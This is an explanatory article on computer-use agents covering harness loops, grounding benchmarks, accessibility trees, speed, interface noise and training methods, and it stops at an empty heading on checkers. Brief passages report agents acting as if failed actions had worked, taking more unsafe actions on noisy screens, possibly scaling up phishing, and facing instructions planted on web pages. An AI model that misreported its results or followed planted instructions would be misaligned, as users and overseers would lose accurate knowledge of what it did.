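# Computer-use agents: AI systems that operate software the way a remote worker does

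## What a computer-use agent is and what it shares with a remote worker

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer on a person's behalf. The person gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find a time that suits four colleagues and email them a proposal". The agent looks at the screen, clicks, types and opens programs until it finishes the job or gives up. Early research systems learned this by trial and error on narrow tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer et al., 2026) reports that the field has since moved towards agents that rely on a general-purpose AI model to work out each step.

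The model in a computer-use agent takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot move a mouse itself. The software around it, called the harness, takes screenshots, passes them to the model, carries out the actions the model specifies and keeps a history of the run. The model specifies each action in a tool call, a short structured message that names an action from a fixed list and gives its details. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, uses the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Partway through, Claude replies with tool calls for a left click at a pair of screen coordinates and a new screenshot. The harness performs the click, returns the new image and calls the model again. The loop ends when Claude replies without a tool call or when the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

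An agent can operate software through a graphical interface, a command line or an API. The graphical interface is the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that people use to operate a program. The command line accepts typed commands, and a single line can rename a thousand files. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that a software maker provides so that other programs can use its product without a screen. Most applications have a graphical interface, whether or not they have an API, which is why OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) described screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface". Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024) said that the model could now use the tools people already use, whereas developers had previously built special tools for it. Because an agent can do damage on a real machine, Anthropic tells developers to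 run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer or account that limits what its actions can affect.

A little notation helps with the argument below. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes every running process. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot of the window in front. Sager and colleagues write the agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i, h_t),$$

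where $i$ is the instruction, $h_t$ is the history of earlier observations and actions, and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule (usually with some randomness in it) that turns all this into a next action. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a trajectory.

### How it differs from a chatbot, a script and a coding agent

A computer-use agent carries out a task, such as changing a password, instead of explaining how to do it as a chatbot might. Sager and colleagues make this distinction in their survey, which excludes any system that only gives advice for a human to follow, even if it first looks things up with external tools.

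Scripted office automation, which the industry calls robotic process automation, also operates software, but it follows a workflow that a person has set in advance, such as opening a form, copying a cell and pressing a button. A computer-use agent chooses its steps as it runs, so people don't have to foresee each one, but they also don't know beforehand exactly what it will do.

A browser-only agent runs the same kind of loop inside web pages. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool for this, which reads and acts on the page itself and does not need a full desktop. A browser-only agent cannot open programs installed on the machine, but this may matter little for an employee whose email, calendar and spreadsheets all run in the browser.

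Coding agents, which read files, write programs and run them from the command line, are harder to separate from computer-use agents. Sager and colleagues exclude coding agents but include agents that write code to operate an interface, so their distinction rests on the task rather than the method. By late 2026 the methods had largely merged. The practical reason, according to *HybridCUA* (2026), is that editing text or handling many files by mouse can take a long run of clicks where a short program would do, and every extra click risks an error that spoils the later steps. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and made every action their agent takes a terminal command. The agent takes a screenshot only when it needs one, and it moves the mouse, also by command, only where a program offers no other way in. With the same model, it earned more partial credit on a test of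 desktop tasks than the published screen-based result, and it cost over a third less.

Commercial systems also combine different ways of operating software. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes an insurance-claims agent that fetches a document through an API, fills in the insurer's web form through a browser, and saves the confirmation as a file. *TClone* (2026) defines computer-use agents broadly, as agents that work through the interfaces people use, including terminals, file systems, windows and browsers. Remote workers also have a command line, even if most never use it, so this broad definition suits a comparison with them.

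### The remote-worker argument

The comparison contains an argument, which runs as follows.

1. A remote worker affects the employer only through a computer.
2. A developer can give an agent the same inputs and outputs that the worker has.
3. So every action open to the worker is open to the agent.

The idea of an AI that uses a computer as a person does is older than the term "computer-use agent". In December 2016 OpenAI announced Universe, a platform for training AI programs. According to MIT Technology Review, the programs took in screen pixels and produced keystrokes and mouse clicks. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reports that the company wanted one AI program to be able to learn whatever people can do on a computer. In 2022 the start-up Adept's *ACT-1* equated general intelligence with the ability to do "anything a human can do in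 front of a computer". The model Adept was demonstrating at the time worked through a Chrome extension.

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" comes from *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first essay in *Situational Awareness*, a series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He named three things that models still lacked, although the phrase is often quoted as though computer use were the only one. The first was the background knowledge of a company that a new employee picks up over weeks of onboarding. The second was the ability to work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes. The third was the ability to use a computer, which he called "perhaps the most straightforward". An agent would need all three to be a drop-in worker that joins Zoom calls, messages colleagues and finishes large projects alone. Aschenbrenner expected such systems by 2027 and thought they could automate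 "all jobs that could be done remotely", but wrote that the error bars were large and that progress might stop at "expert chatbots".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to the argument about interfaces. His definition of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), repeated in the later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes "all the 'interfaces' available to a human working virtually", listed as text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. The system can take any action that this interface enables, including giving directions to people and ordering materials. It must also do these things better than the most capable humans and be able to work alone for days or weeks. So neither author holds that a mouse and a keyboard are enough to make a worker. The three-line argument covers only the part of their claims that concerns the interface,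 which is worth testing separately.

### Does the argument hold?

Epoch AI, a research group, defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. It used an AI model, GPT-4o, to label the job tasks in a US government database of occupations, and checked a small sample by hand. About 34% of the tasks could be done remotely, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37% of jobs can be done from home. Epoch AI suggests that this figure is higher because the study asked what people could manage at home during a pandemic, when standards had slipped. By Epoch AI's stricter count, a minority of occupations qualify as remote work, though most of the others include some tasks that do.

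Even fully remote workers sometimes need their bodies for work. Some have to use a physical security token, a small device that shows a changing code or waits for the touch of a finger before it lets anyone log in. An agent cannot touch the token. A colleague could touch it instead, or the employer could switch to a login method that runs in software. Both workarounds are easy, but the employer bought the token to prove that a particular person was there, and they give up that proof. OpenAI was cautious with its first computer-use product, which asked the user before entering login details or responding to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

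The second premise holds less well in a live video meeting, which is Aschenbrenner's first example of computer use. In 2024 Anthropic described Claude's view of the screen as a "flipbook", a series of stills in which the model could miss a brief notification. Anthropic's current toolset still works from screenshots. None of its 17 actions records or plays sound, so an agent with only that toolset could not hear or speak in the meeting. Sager and colleagues found that research systems commonly rely on the screen staying the same between actions, but in a live meeting it keeps changing.

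These are limits of particular harnesses, though, and developers can build others. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) receives video clips as well as screenshots, and a developer could connect a speech system to the meeting software's microphone. The second premise therefore seems sound in principle, but it is false of many agents as developers set them up. Anyone who applies the argument to a product has to check its inputs and outputs.

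There is also a premise that the argument leaves out. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the computer's response to an action as

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

In the formula, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on who acted. This is accurate enough for most office software. The account is part of the state, and a spreadsheet responds the same way to a keystroke from a logged-in account, whoever sent it. The argument therefore applies widely, but it fails where someone else involved cares who is at the keyboard.

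The clearest example is an identity check, such as a bank asking a new customer to hold a passport up to the camera. An agent might be able to send the same pixels as the customer, but the bank wants to know whose face it is, and an agent has no passport. It could pass only by presenting a person's identity as its own, which would be impersonation.

A computer-use agent can sign a contract online, often with one click on a button marked "I agree". Whether the click binds the company depends on whether the company gave the signer authority to commit it, as it would for a junior employee. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* advises developers to have a human confirm financial transactions, agreement to terms of service and anything else that needs a person's consent.

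Physical work does little to weaken the argument, because a remote worker cannot carry a box in the office either. The worker asks or pays somebody to do it, and an agent can send the same message or place the same order. Amodei makes this point about directing experiments, and adds that an AI could run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'* reports a similar view from Cotra, an AI forecaster, who thinks systems better than the best humans at any remote computer task could draw on human physical labour.

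*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* describes an agent that entered four competitions at a computer-vision conference, on the kinds of tasks robots face, using only a keyboard and mouse. The researchers had to write a separate application for each competition, with controls made for that task. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can act in the physical world through a keyboard where someone has built the right software. It is weaker evidence that an agent could do the same with ordinary workplace software.

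An agent with the same channels and account as a remote worker can perform any action the worker performs through the computer, unless the action's effect depends on a human having performed it. This covers a great deal of office work.

Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, objects to the comparison for a different reason. In *Computer Use*, Su argues that these agents are mainly valuable for tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as claiming small refunds and fixing dead links. If so, "remote worker" is a poor guide to how people will use the agents, though it may still describe what they can do. The comparison may also lead developers to give agents an employee's independence where a tool that waits for instructions would work better.

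### Possible, competent and authorised

The claim that an agent operates software the way a remote worker does mixes three separate questions: which actions are possible for the agent, which it performs well, and which it is allowed to take. The argument above addresses only the first.

An agent's competence can vary a great deal even when the actions available to it stay the same. In early trials, OpenAI asked its agent to find a London concert hall on a booking website, given a date, a size and a maximum price. The agent succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 10 when the prompt spelled out the hours and suggested checking the site's filters, though every click it needed was available both times. That agent dates from January 2025 and later systems are much stronger, but Anthropic still warns in its current guide that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without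 checking the result.

An agent that does bookkeeping badly may still be able to delete a company's financial records. The risk depends partly on how the agent operates the computer. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes command-line actions as "far more consequential and irreversible" than clicks. An agent can also do more than the worker it replaces, because a company can run many copies of it at once. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) notes that a system directing several agents could scale up phishing or spam.

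Authority is what the user, the employer and the system's owner have allowed. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats permissions as part of the task, alongside the objective, the constraints and the resources. An agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden route has therefore not done what it was asked to do. Developers can add their own restrictions. OpenAI's first agent, for example, declined banking transactions, although a transfer takes the same clicks and keystrokes as any other web form.

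Many limits on a human employee's authority are unwritten. A payroll clerk's login may give access to every salary record in the firm, but the employer expects the clerk to open only those needed for this month's payments, and has probably never said so. An agent using the clerk's account gets the same access, but someone has to tell it what the employer expects. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* calls for safeguards on which applications, websites, files and accounts an agent may reach. Such safeguards are coarser than the authority a user means to give. For example, a user may let an agent into an email account to draft replies but not to send them.

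## How an agent reads a screen and operates it

Once an agent has access to an account, it works there in rounds. Suppose a user asks it to change the delivery address on an online order. One round goes like this:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and the history so far.
2. The model interprets the image. It might recognise an order page with an "Edit address" link in the top right corner.
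3. The model chooses an action and writes it as a tool call, here a left click at the position of the link.
4. The harness performs the click.
5. The harness gives the page a moment to respond and takes a new screenshot, which starts the next round.

A click can fail, and the agent can detect this only from the new screenshot. OpenAI and Google describe this loop in their developer guides, and Google's Gemini 3 models also give a reason for each action. The harness can be very simple. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop of fewer than 20 lines of Python, to which a developer adds a function that calls the model.

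The model chooses from a few kinds of action. OpenAI's computer tool can click, double-click, drag, move the pointer, scroll, type text, press keys, wait and take a screenshot. Anthropic's can also zoom in. Agents wait because pages take time to load. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, clicks made up 27% of the agents' actions, terminal commands 25%, keyboard shortcuts 14% and waiting 14%.

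### From an intention to a point on the screen

The model often sees a smaller picture than a person at the same screen would. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* advises developers to shrink screenshots before sending them, because the service limits the size of the images it processes. The model then gives its click in the coordinates of the small image, and the harness has to convert them back. If a 1920×1080 screen shrinks to 1280×720, a click at (640, 300) becomes

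$$x = 640 \times \frac{1920}{1280} = 960, \qquad y = 300 \times \frac{1080}{720} = 450.$$

A harness that skipped this conversion would click 320 pixels too far left and 150 pixels too high, so the model could read the page correctly and still miss its target. Shrinking the image also removes detail, since an icon 24 pixels wide becomes only 16 pixels wide.

Sager and colleagues describe grounding as turning an abstract action, such as "click submit button", into one the computer can execute, such as a click at a pair of screen coordinates. An agent can fail at this even when its plan is right.

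*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests only grounding. Each of its 1,581 items pairs a full screenshot with an instruction that fits exactly one control on it, such as "delete file or folder". Most of the screenshots come from professional software such as AutoCAD or Photoshop. The model answers with a point on the screenshot, which counts as correct if it falls inside a box that an experienced user of the software drew around the control. The targets cover 0.07% of the image on average, which on a 1920×1080 screen would be a square about 38 pixels wide.

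The best model scored 18.9% when the test came out. Li and colleagues raised the score to 48.1% without retraining the model, by having a second model suggest where to look and then cropping the image to those areas. Much of the difficulty therefore came from searching a large image for a small target. Newer models need less help. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without tools. A version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards scored 87.3%.

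A score of 92.7% means a miss on about one item in 14. At that rate, an agent would make 20 clicks without a miss only about 22% of the time ($0.927^{20} \approx 0.22$). This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary office work, where most buttons are larger than those in the test and the next screenshot usually shows that a click went wrong. But the test doesn't measure how well an agent chooses which control to use, because the instruction already specifies it.

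### Screenshots and accessibility trees

An agent can also read the screen as text. Operating systems and browsers provide an accessibility tree, a structured description of the controls on the screen, which screen readers use to read an interface aloud to blind people. Each entry typically gives a control's type, its position, whether it responds to a click, and a short name if the developer supplied one. With a good tree, an agent can select the "Submit" button by name instead of finding it in the image.

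The tree can also contain facts that a screenshot leaves out. *Tactile* (2026) gives the example of the word "Send". A screenshot usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to a working button, or what change would confirm that the message was sent.

The tree's weakness is that it depends on developers to fill it in. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. In the newer collection, from 2024, only 57% of the elements that needed a description had one. For text fields, checkboxes and other input controls, the share was 27%, or 31% if a field's hint text counts as its name. In the older collection, from 2017, 18% of all elements that needed a description had one, but the two collections cover different apps, so the difference does not measure progress over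 time.

These gaps can also distort test results. The newer collection includes recordings of people carrying out tasks. On the screens they visited, the icons without text that people tapped had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than those they didn't tap. An agent that relies on the tree may therefore do better on the recorded tasks than in the rest of the app.

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that a tree can also add thousands of tokens to every step (tokens are the fragments of text that models process and developers pay for). The study suggests that the extra information may still save time in some programs, such as the image editor GIMP.

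Many researchers have moved to screenshots for reasons like these. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses screenshots alone in its main experiments because every platform can supply them. Sager and colleagues recommend the same for general-purpose agents. They cite tests on realistic websites in which agents that read the page's code succeeded less than 10% of the time, while an agent that saw images succeeded up to 38% of the time. But the agents also ran on different models, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the tests are weak evidence about the effect of the input format itself.

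*Tactile* uses the accessibility tree first, and when that isn't enough, it tries text recognition and then vision. Where both the tree and a screenshot are available, it makes sense to combine them, because a screenshot can reveal a control that is missing from the tree, and the tree can show that a visible button is disabled.

### Clicking and code

Much computer work does not require looking at the screen. In the behaviour analysis in *OSWORLD 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used code, APIs or file operations for 78% of its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 used them for about 37% of its actions and the graphical interface for another 37%. GPT-5.5 did well when a task offered structured access, such as through an API or files, but was weaker when a requirement appeared only on the visible page. For example, a web form might show a warning only after the user presses "Next", and an agent that submitted the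 data through code could miss it.

Agents that kept switching between the two approaches did worst. MiniMax M3 switched most among the four models in this part of the analysis, and 45% of its runs scored zero. The switching may not have caused the low scores, since a weaker model may switch because its first approach has failed. The analysis also used only one run per model.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which screen-only agents and command-line agents were given the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting states and checkers. The best screen-only agent passed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line agents worked through prepared sets of commands, and the pass rate rose to 69.3% when the researchers used the checkers to guide additions to these sets. Much of the original gap therefore came from missing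 commands. The 69.3% figure is probably too optimistic for an ordinary office, where developers would have no such checkers to guide them.

An agent can also combine the two methods in one action. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra operates a desktop by writing short Python programs that move the mouse, type and take screenshots. It is instructed to check the screen after a short group of actions.

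### Batching and memory

With batching, the model lists several actions in one reply, and the harness performs them in order before calling the model again. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude clicks on a search box, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot in one reply.

On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 103 steps per task with batching, which groups several tool calls into one step, and 190 without. Batching led to more tool calls per task (about 482, against 190) but fewer model calls. Claude also finished slightly more of the tasks with batching, at slightly lower cost.

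Batching is risky because the later actions assume the earlier ones worked as expected. If Claude's click missed the search box, "pictures of cats" would go into whatever field was active. A harness can guard against some of these errors. For example, sample code from OpenAI rechecks a target's position just before clicking, in case the page has changed since the click was approved.

During a long task, screenshots and actions can also fill the agent's context window, which is the limited amount of material a model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. As OpenAI points out, each summary can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt failed. In the company's Codex software, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. OpenAI introduced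 this as an experimental feature and illustrated it with coding, so it's unclear how much it helps with office work.

The agents tested in *OSWORLD 2.0* (June 2026) clicked and coded well but often lost track of the task. One task was to file an expense claim, which required following a PDF guide, matching receipts to bank records, retrieving an employee's details from an old report, and taking account of an email that arrived partway through. On such tasks, agents forgot constraints, missed new information and guessed when they should have asked the user. Better memory would solve only part of this, because the agents also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

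### Speed

Aggarwal and colleagues timed 56 combinations of model, harness and settings on 50 tasks from OSWorld, an older benchmark of short desktop tasks. They ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. The table gives averages per task for some of the combinations. The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through a problem in text before it acts. The score includes partial credit.

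| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Time | Rounds of action | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | 14.0 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | 5.9 | $0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | 7.1 | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | 16.6 | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | 27.2 | $0.22 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | 11.7 | $0.50 |

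Agents with nearly the same score can differ about fivefold in how long they take. Batching, which means sending several actions in one reply, explains some of the difference. Limiting GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply at its extra-high setting raised its time from 127 to 183 seconds and left its score unchanged.

More reasoning sometimes saves time. The older Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium, because with little reasoning it kept repeating actions that did not work. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, moving from low to medium doubled the time and brought no benefit on these tasks, though it helped a great deal on the longer ones in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Developers therefore have to test the setting on the kind of work they want the agent to do.

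A faster harness does not always make an agent faster. A typical harness takes two to three seconds to perform an action and return a screenshot, mostly because it pauses for a fixed two seconds, which gives programs time to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that took 2 to 28 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one case, the agent opened the "Save As" window and got back a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

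Long tasks can take an agent tens of minutes, though reported times vary. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on *OSWORLD 2.0* and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. On the same benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues measured GPT-6 Astra at about 15 minutes per task with its high reasoning setting and about 21 with extra high. The two groups used different sets of tasks and timed them differently, so times from different sources are a poor basis for comparing agents.

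### When the screen changes

At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 seconds per round on the short tasks, which is long enough for a screen to change. The formula $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ assumes that nothing happens between the screenshot and the action. If the screen has meanwhile moved on to a state $s'_t$, the result is instead

$$s_{t+1} = T(s'_t, a_t),$$

although the model chose $a_t$ from a picture of $s_t$. Suppose the model has decided to click at (960, 450), and a banner then loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down by 60 pixels. The click lands on whatever used to be 60 pixels above the button. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes a booking task with a pop-up that keeps moving, so any position the model reads from a screenshot may be out of date by the time the harness clicks.

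Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, measured the damage from such disturbances by running agents on 207 web and phone tasks with and without interface noise, such as pop-ups, delays, misleading labels and incoming calls. The benchmark's 42 types of noise are all meant to imitate everyday conditions rather than an attack. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts of up to ten steps each.

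All seven agents did worse with noise. The five web agents lost between 14% and 43% of their success rate, and the strongest fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The two phone agents each completed 40% of the tasks on clean screens, but with noise one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%. The phone figures are rough because there were only 35 tasks, but agents with equal scores on clean screens can evidently differ a lot on noisy ones.

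Noise in timing, such as delays and interruptions, did the most harm, with an average loss of 35%. The loss was 27% for misleading or contradictory content, 23% for controls that responded in unexpected ways, and 16% for changes in appearance.

With visual noise, several agents that selected elements from the page's structure lost more performance than the agents that clicked on coordinates. This is surprising, because a button keeps its identity in that structure when it moves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because the agents also differed in many other ways.

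Noise also made the agents less safe. The agent built on Anthropic's computer-use software, running Claude Opus 4.8, avoided unsafe actions and results in 98.6% of runs on clean screens but only 78.6% on noisy ones. Nobody was attacking the agent, and the user's request was the same in both conditions. Safety scores measured on clean screens may therefore overstate how safe an agent is in ordinary use.

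The ten-step limit probably makes the losses look larger than they would be in practice, because it leaves an agent few steps to recover. However, people completed a sample of the noisy tasks within the limit. Counting the best of three attempts makes the losses look smaller, since a user who delegates a purchase wants it to go right the first time.

### Interfaces built for agents

Developers could also change the software instead of the agent. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) argue in *A Decade in a Day* that desktop programs were designed for ordinary users, who find controls by eye, and for programmers, who read documentation and combine low-level functions. An agent has to imitate one or the other.

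One study tested what makes software easier for agents by changing only the release of each program and keeping the agent and tasks the same. The agents used each program's programming interface instead of the screen. They did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of two models and six programs. One task was to map countries' GDP in bands of equal width using the mapping program QGIS. In an old release, the agent had to construct eleven bands itself, and it failed after 33 turns. A newer release had a function that made all the bands from a single width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

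Wu, Tao and Guo concluded that an agent needs commands that are easy to find and correspond to whole goals, and a way to read back what it has changed. They built ANIS, a system that generates such commands by trying out what an installed program can do. Across eight programs, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 74.5% of tasks with these commands, compared with 68.5% with the programs' own functions, and used about 75% fewer tokens. In a version of ANIS without the commands for whole goals, telling the agent not to use the read-back commands cut success from 72.3% to 60.3%.

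The experiment compared ANIS with functions written by programmers, so it does not show that purpose-built commands work better than clicking. Coverage is the main practical problem, as it was for the command-line agents of Zhou and colleagues. ANIS did worse than the original functions in two design programs, scoring 77.4% against 96.8% in FreeCAD and 51.4% against 54.3% in Blender. Many operations in these programs depend on how objects already relate to one another, and ANIS left some of them out because it could not verify them automatically. A rival system for generating commands scored 17.4% overall, and almost all of its failures came from missing commands.

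ANIS also needed 17 to 36 hours to process each program. That time is easier to justify for software that thousands of people use every day than for a supplier's web portal that an employee opens twice a year. An agent that can read the screen can use the portal without any preparation, so purpose-built interfaces are more likely to reduce clicking than to replace it.

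## How models learn to use computers

An AI model that can describe a screenshot accurately may not be able to choose which button to press next. Developers train models to do this in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded examples of computer use. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

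OpenAI researchers applied both methods to web tasks in *World of Bits* (2017) and concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). In 2022 a DeepMind team trained an agent on recordings of human mouse and keyboard use, then with reinforcement learning. The agent matched average human performance on a set of short web tasks.

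OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent, an early and widely documented product, in January 2025. It combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. The agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. It did much better on familiar kinds of software. In small trials, it added a shopping list to a to-do app in 10 of 10 attempts but formatted a text in an online HTML editor in only 4 of 10. OpenAI attributed the agent's difficulties to interfaces it had rarely encountered in training. The company also trained it to ask the user before submitting an order or sending an email, and designed it to ignore instructions planted on web pages.

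### Learning from recordings

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the clearest accounts of such data come from open projects. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu Linux. A tool on each person's own computer recorded screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree.

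One task can produce thousands of low-level signals. Software merges these into actions, such as a click at a position or a line of typed text, and pairs each action with a picture of the screen just before it. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the correct button, so a model trained on pictures from that moment could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore use the last distinct frame before the mouse started to move.

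In the notation used earlier, training on these pairs minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, i, h_t)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $a_t$ is the action the person took, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the recorded steps. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives a high probability to what the person did.

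Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate only the actions in about 27,000 recordings of people using computers, and it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. A recording shows what someone did but not why, so the team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the missing reasoning for each step, including what had changed on the screen and what to do next. They also kept recordings that contained mistakes. The model was not trained on the mistaken actions, but it was trained on later steps, where the reasoning can include what went wrong and how to recover. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld. Some of that gain may come from its size and from other changes to the training method.

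Such recordings are scarce because people rarely publish logs of their keystrokes the way they publish documents and photographs, so someone has to make them on purpose. For AgentNet, Wang and colleagues recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites, and had every task checked by hand. The recordings average 18.6 steps, up from averages of 5.5 to 15.3 in earlier collections. They are still short compared with *OSWORLD 2.0*, where Claude Opus 4.8 needed more than 100 steps per task.

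Agents can produce the recordings instead of people. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) presents 93,000 synthetic trajectories, which yield 3.1 million training examples. A single pass through them raised the OSWorld score of UI-TARS 7B, an open model, from 26.3% to 45.0%. Training it on AgentNet's human recordings instead lowered its score to about 10%. This shows that adding human recordings can make a capable model worse. It does not show that a human recording is worth less than a synthetic one, because the synthetic set had about four times as many trajectories.

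Synthetic data consists mostly of tasks that current agents can already do. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) therefore added recordings of people doing real workflows to its agents' successful attempts.

### Learning by practice

*UI-Mate* is a more recent open system whose developers published a detailed training recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, the model practises in an environment built for each task. A language model writes code that creates the files, opens the applications and sets everything to a fixed starting state. The code varies the wallpaper and window layout so that the agent doesn't come to depend on them. It also copies in real documents where it can, since those written by a language model tend to be short and full of placeholders.

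The agent then attempts the task, and a checker inspects the final state of the computer. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory of one attempt, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that produced it, and $R(\tau)$ is the checker's score, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over many tasks and attempts, so $J(\theta)$ is the agent's success rate on the training tasks.

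To raise this rate, the developers run several attempts at the same task and compare the scores. Suppose two attempts succeed in 10 rounds each and two fail in 30 rounds each. The average score is 0.5, so a simple comparison gives the successful attempts +0.5 and the failed ones −0.5. Training applies that number to every round, and the failures would count three times as much as the successes because they contain 60 rounds against 20. *UI-Mate* corrects for this by weighting the average by length:

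$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j T_j R_j}{\sum_j T_j} = \frac{10 + 10}{80} = 0.25, \qquad A_j = R_j - \mu,$$

where $T_j$ is the number of rounds in attempt $j$ and $R_j$ is its score. The advantage $A_j$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the actions in that attempt. Each round of a successful attempt now gets +0.75 and each round of a failed one −0.25, so the two sides balance.

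If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Developers therefore need tasks that the agent completes only some of the time, and they need new ones as it improves. *UI-Mate* devotes part of the agent's practice to the kinds of application in which it is doing worse than average.

A single score is also crude feedback on a long attempt, because a good step in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the step that caused the failure. To address this, *UI-Mate* optionally uses a second model to identify milestones from successful attempts and mark the steps that caused each failure. Training then concentrates on those steps.

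Practice on this scale needs a large supply of tasks and cheap computers to run them on. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers over 30,000 tasks with checkers, drawn from 12 benchmarks and from lightweight copies of OSWorld's desktop that don't need a full virtual machine. A developer who trains on benchmark tasks has to test on different ones, which is why Wang and colleagues kept OSWorld's tasks out of AgentNet.

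On its own benchmark of 100 long office tasks, *UI-Mate* raised the share of tasks in which every requirement was met from 23.3% for the original open model to 41.0%, and the partial score from 52.4% to 76.9%. These gains come from the whole recipe, so they do not separate the effect of practice from that of imitation.

A recording can also help after training. *UI-Mate* can take one demonstration of a task, split it into subtasks, and show the agent the steps for the current subtask while it works. The steps include no screen coordinates, and the agent has to follow the live screen wherever the steps don't match it. On 33 of the office tasks, one demonstration raised the agent's rate of full completion from 17.2% to 35.4%. Each demonstration was a stronger agent's successful run at the same task, so this is closer to giving a new employee exact instructions than to teaching a general procedure.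 The developers also collected human recordings of related tasks, which would better test whether the agent can learn a general procedure, but they left the systematic evaluation for later.

### When the checker tests only part of the goal

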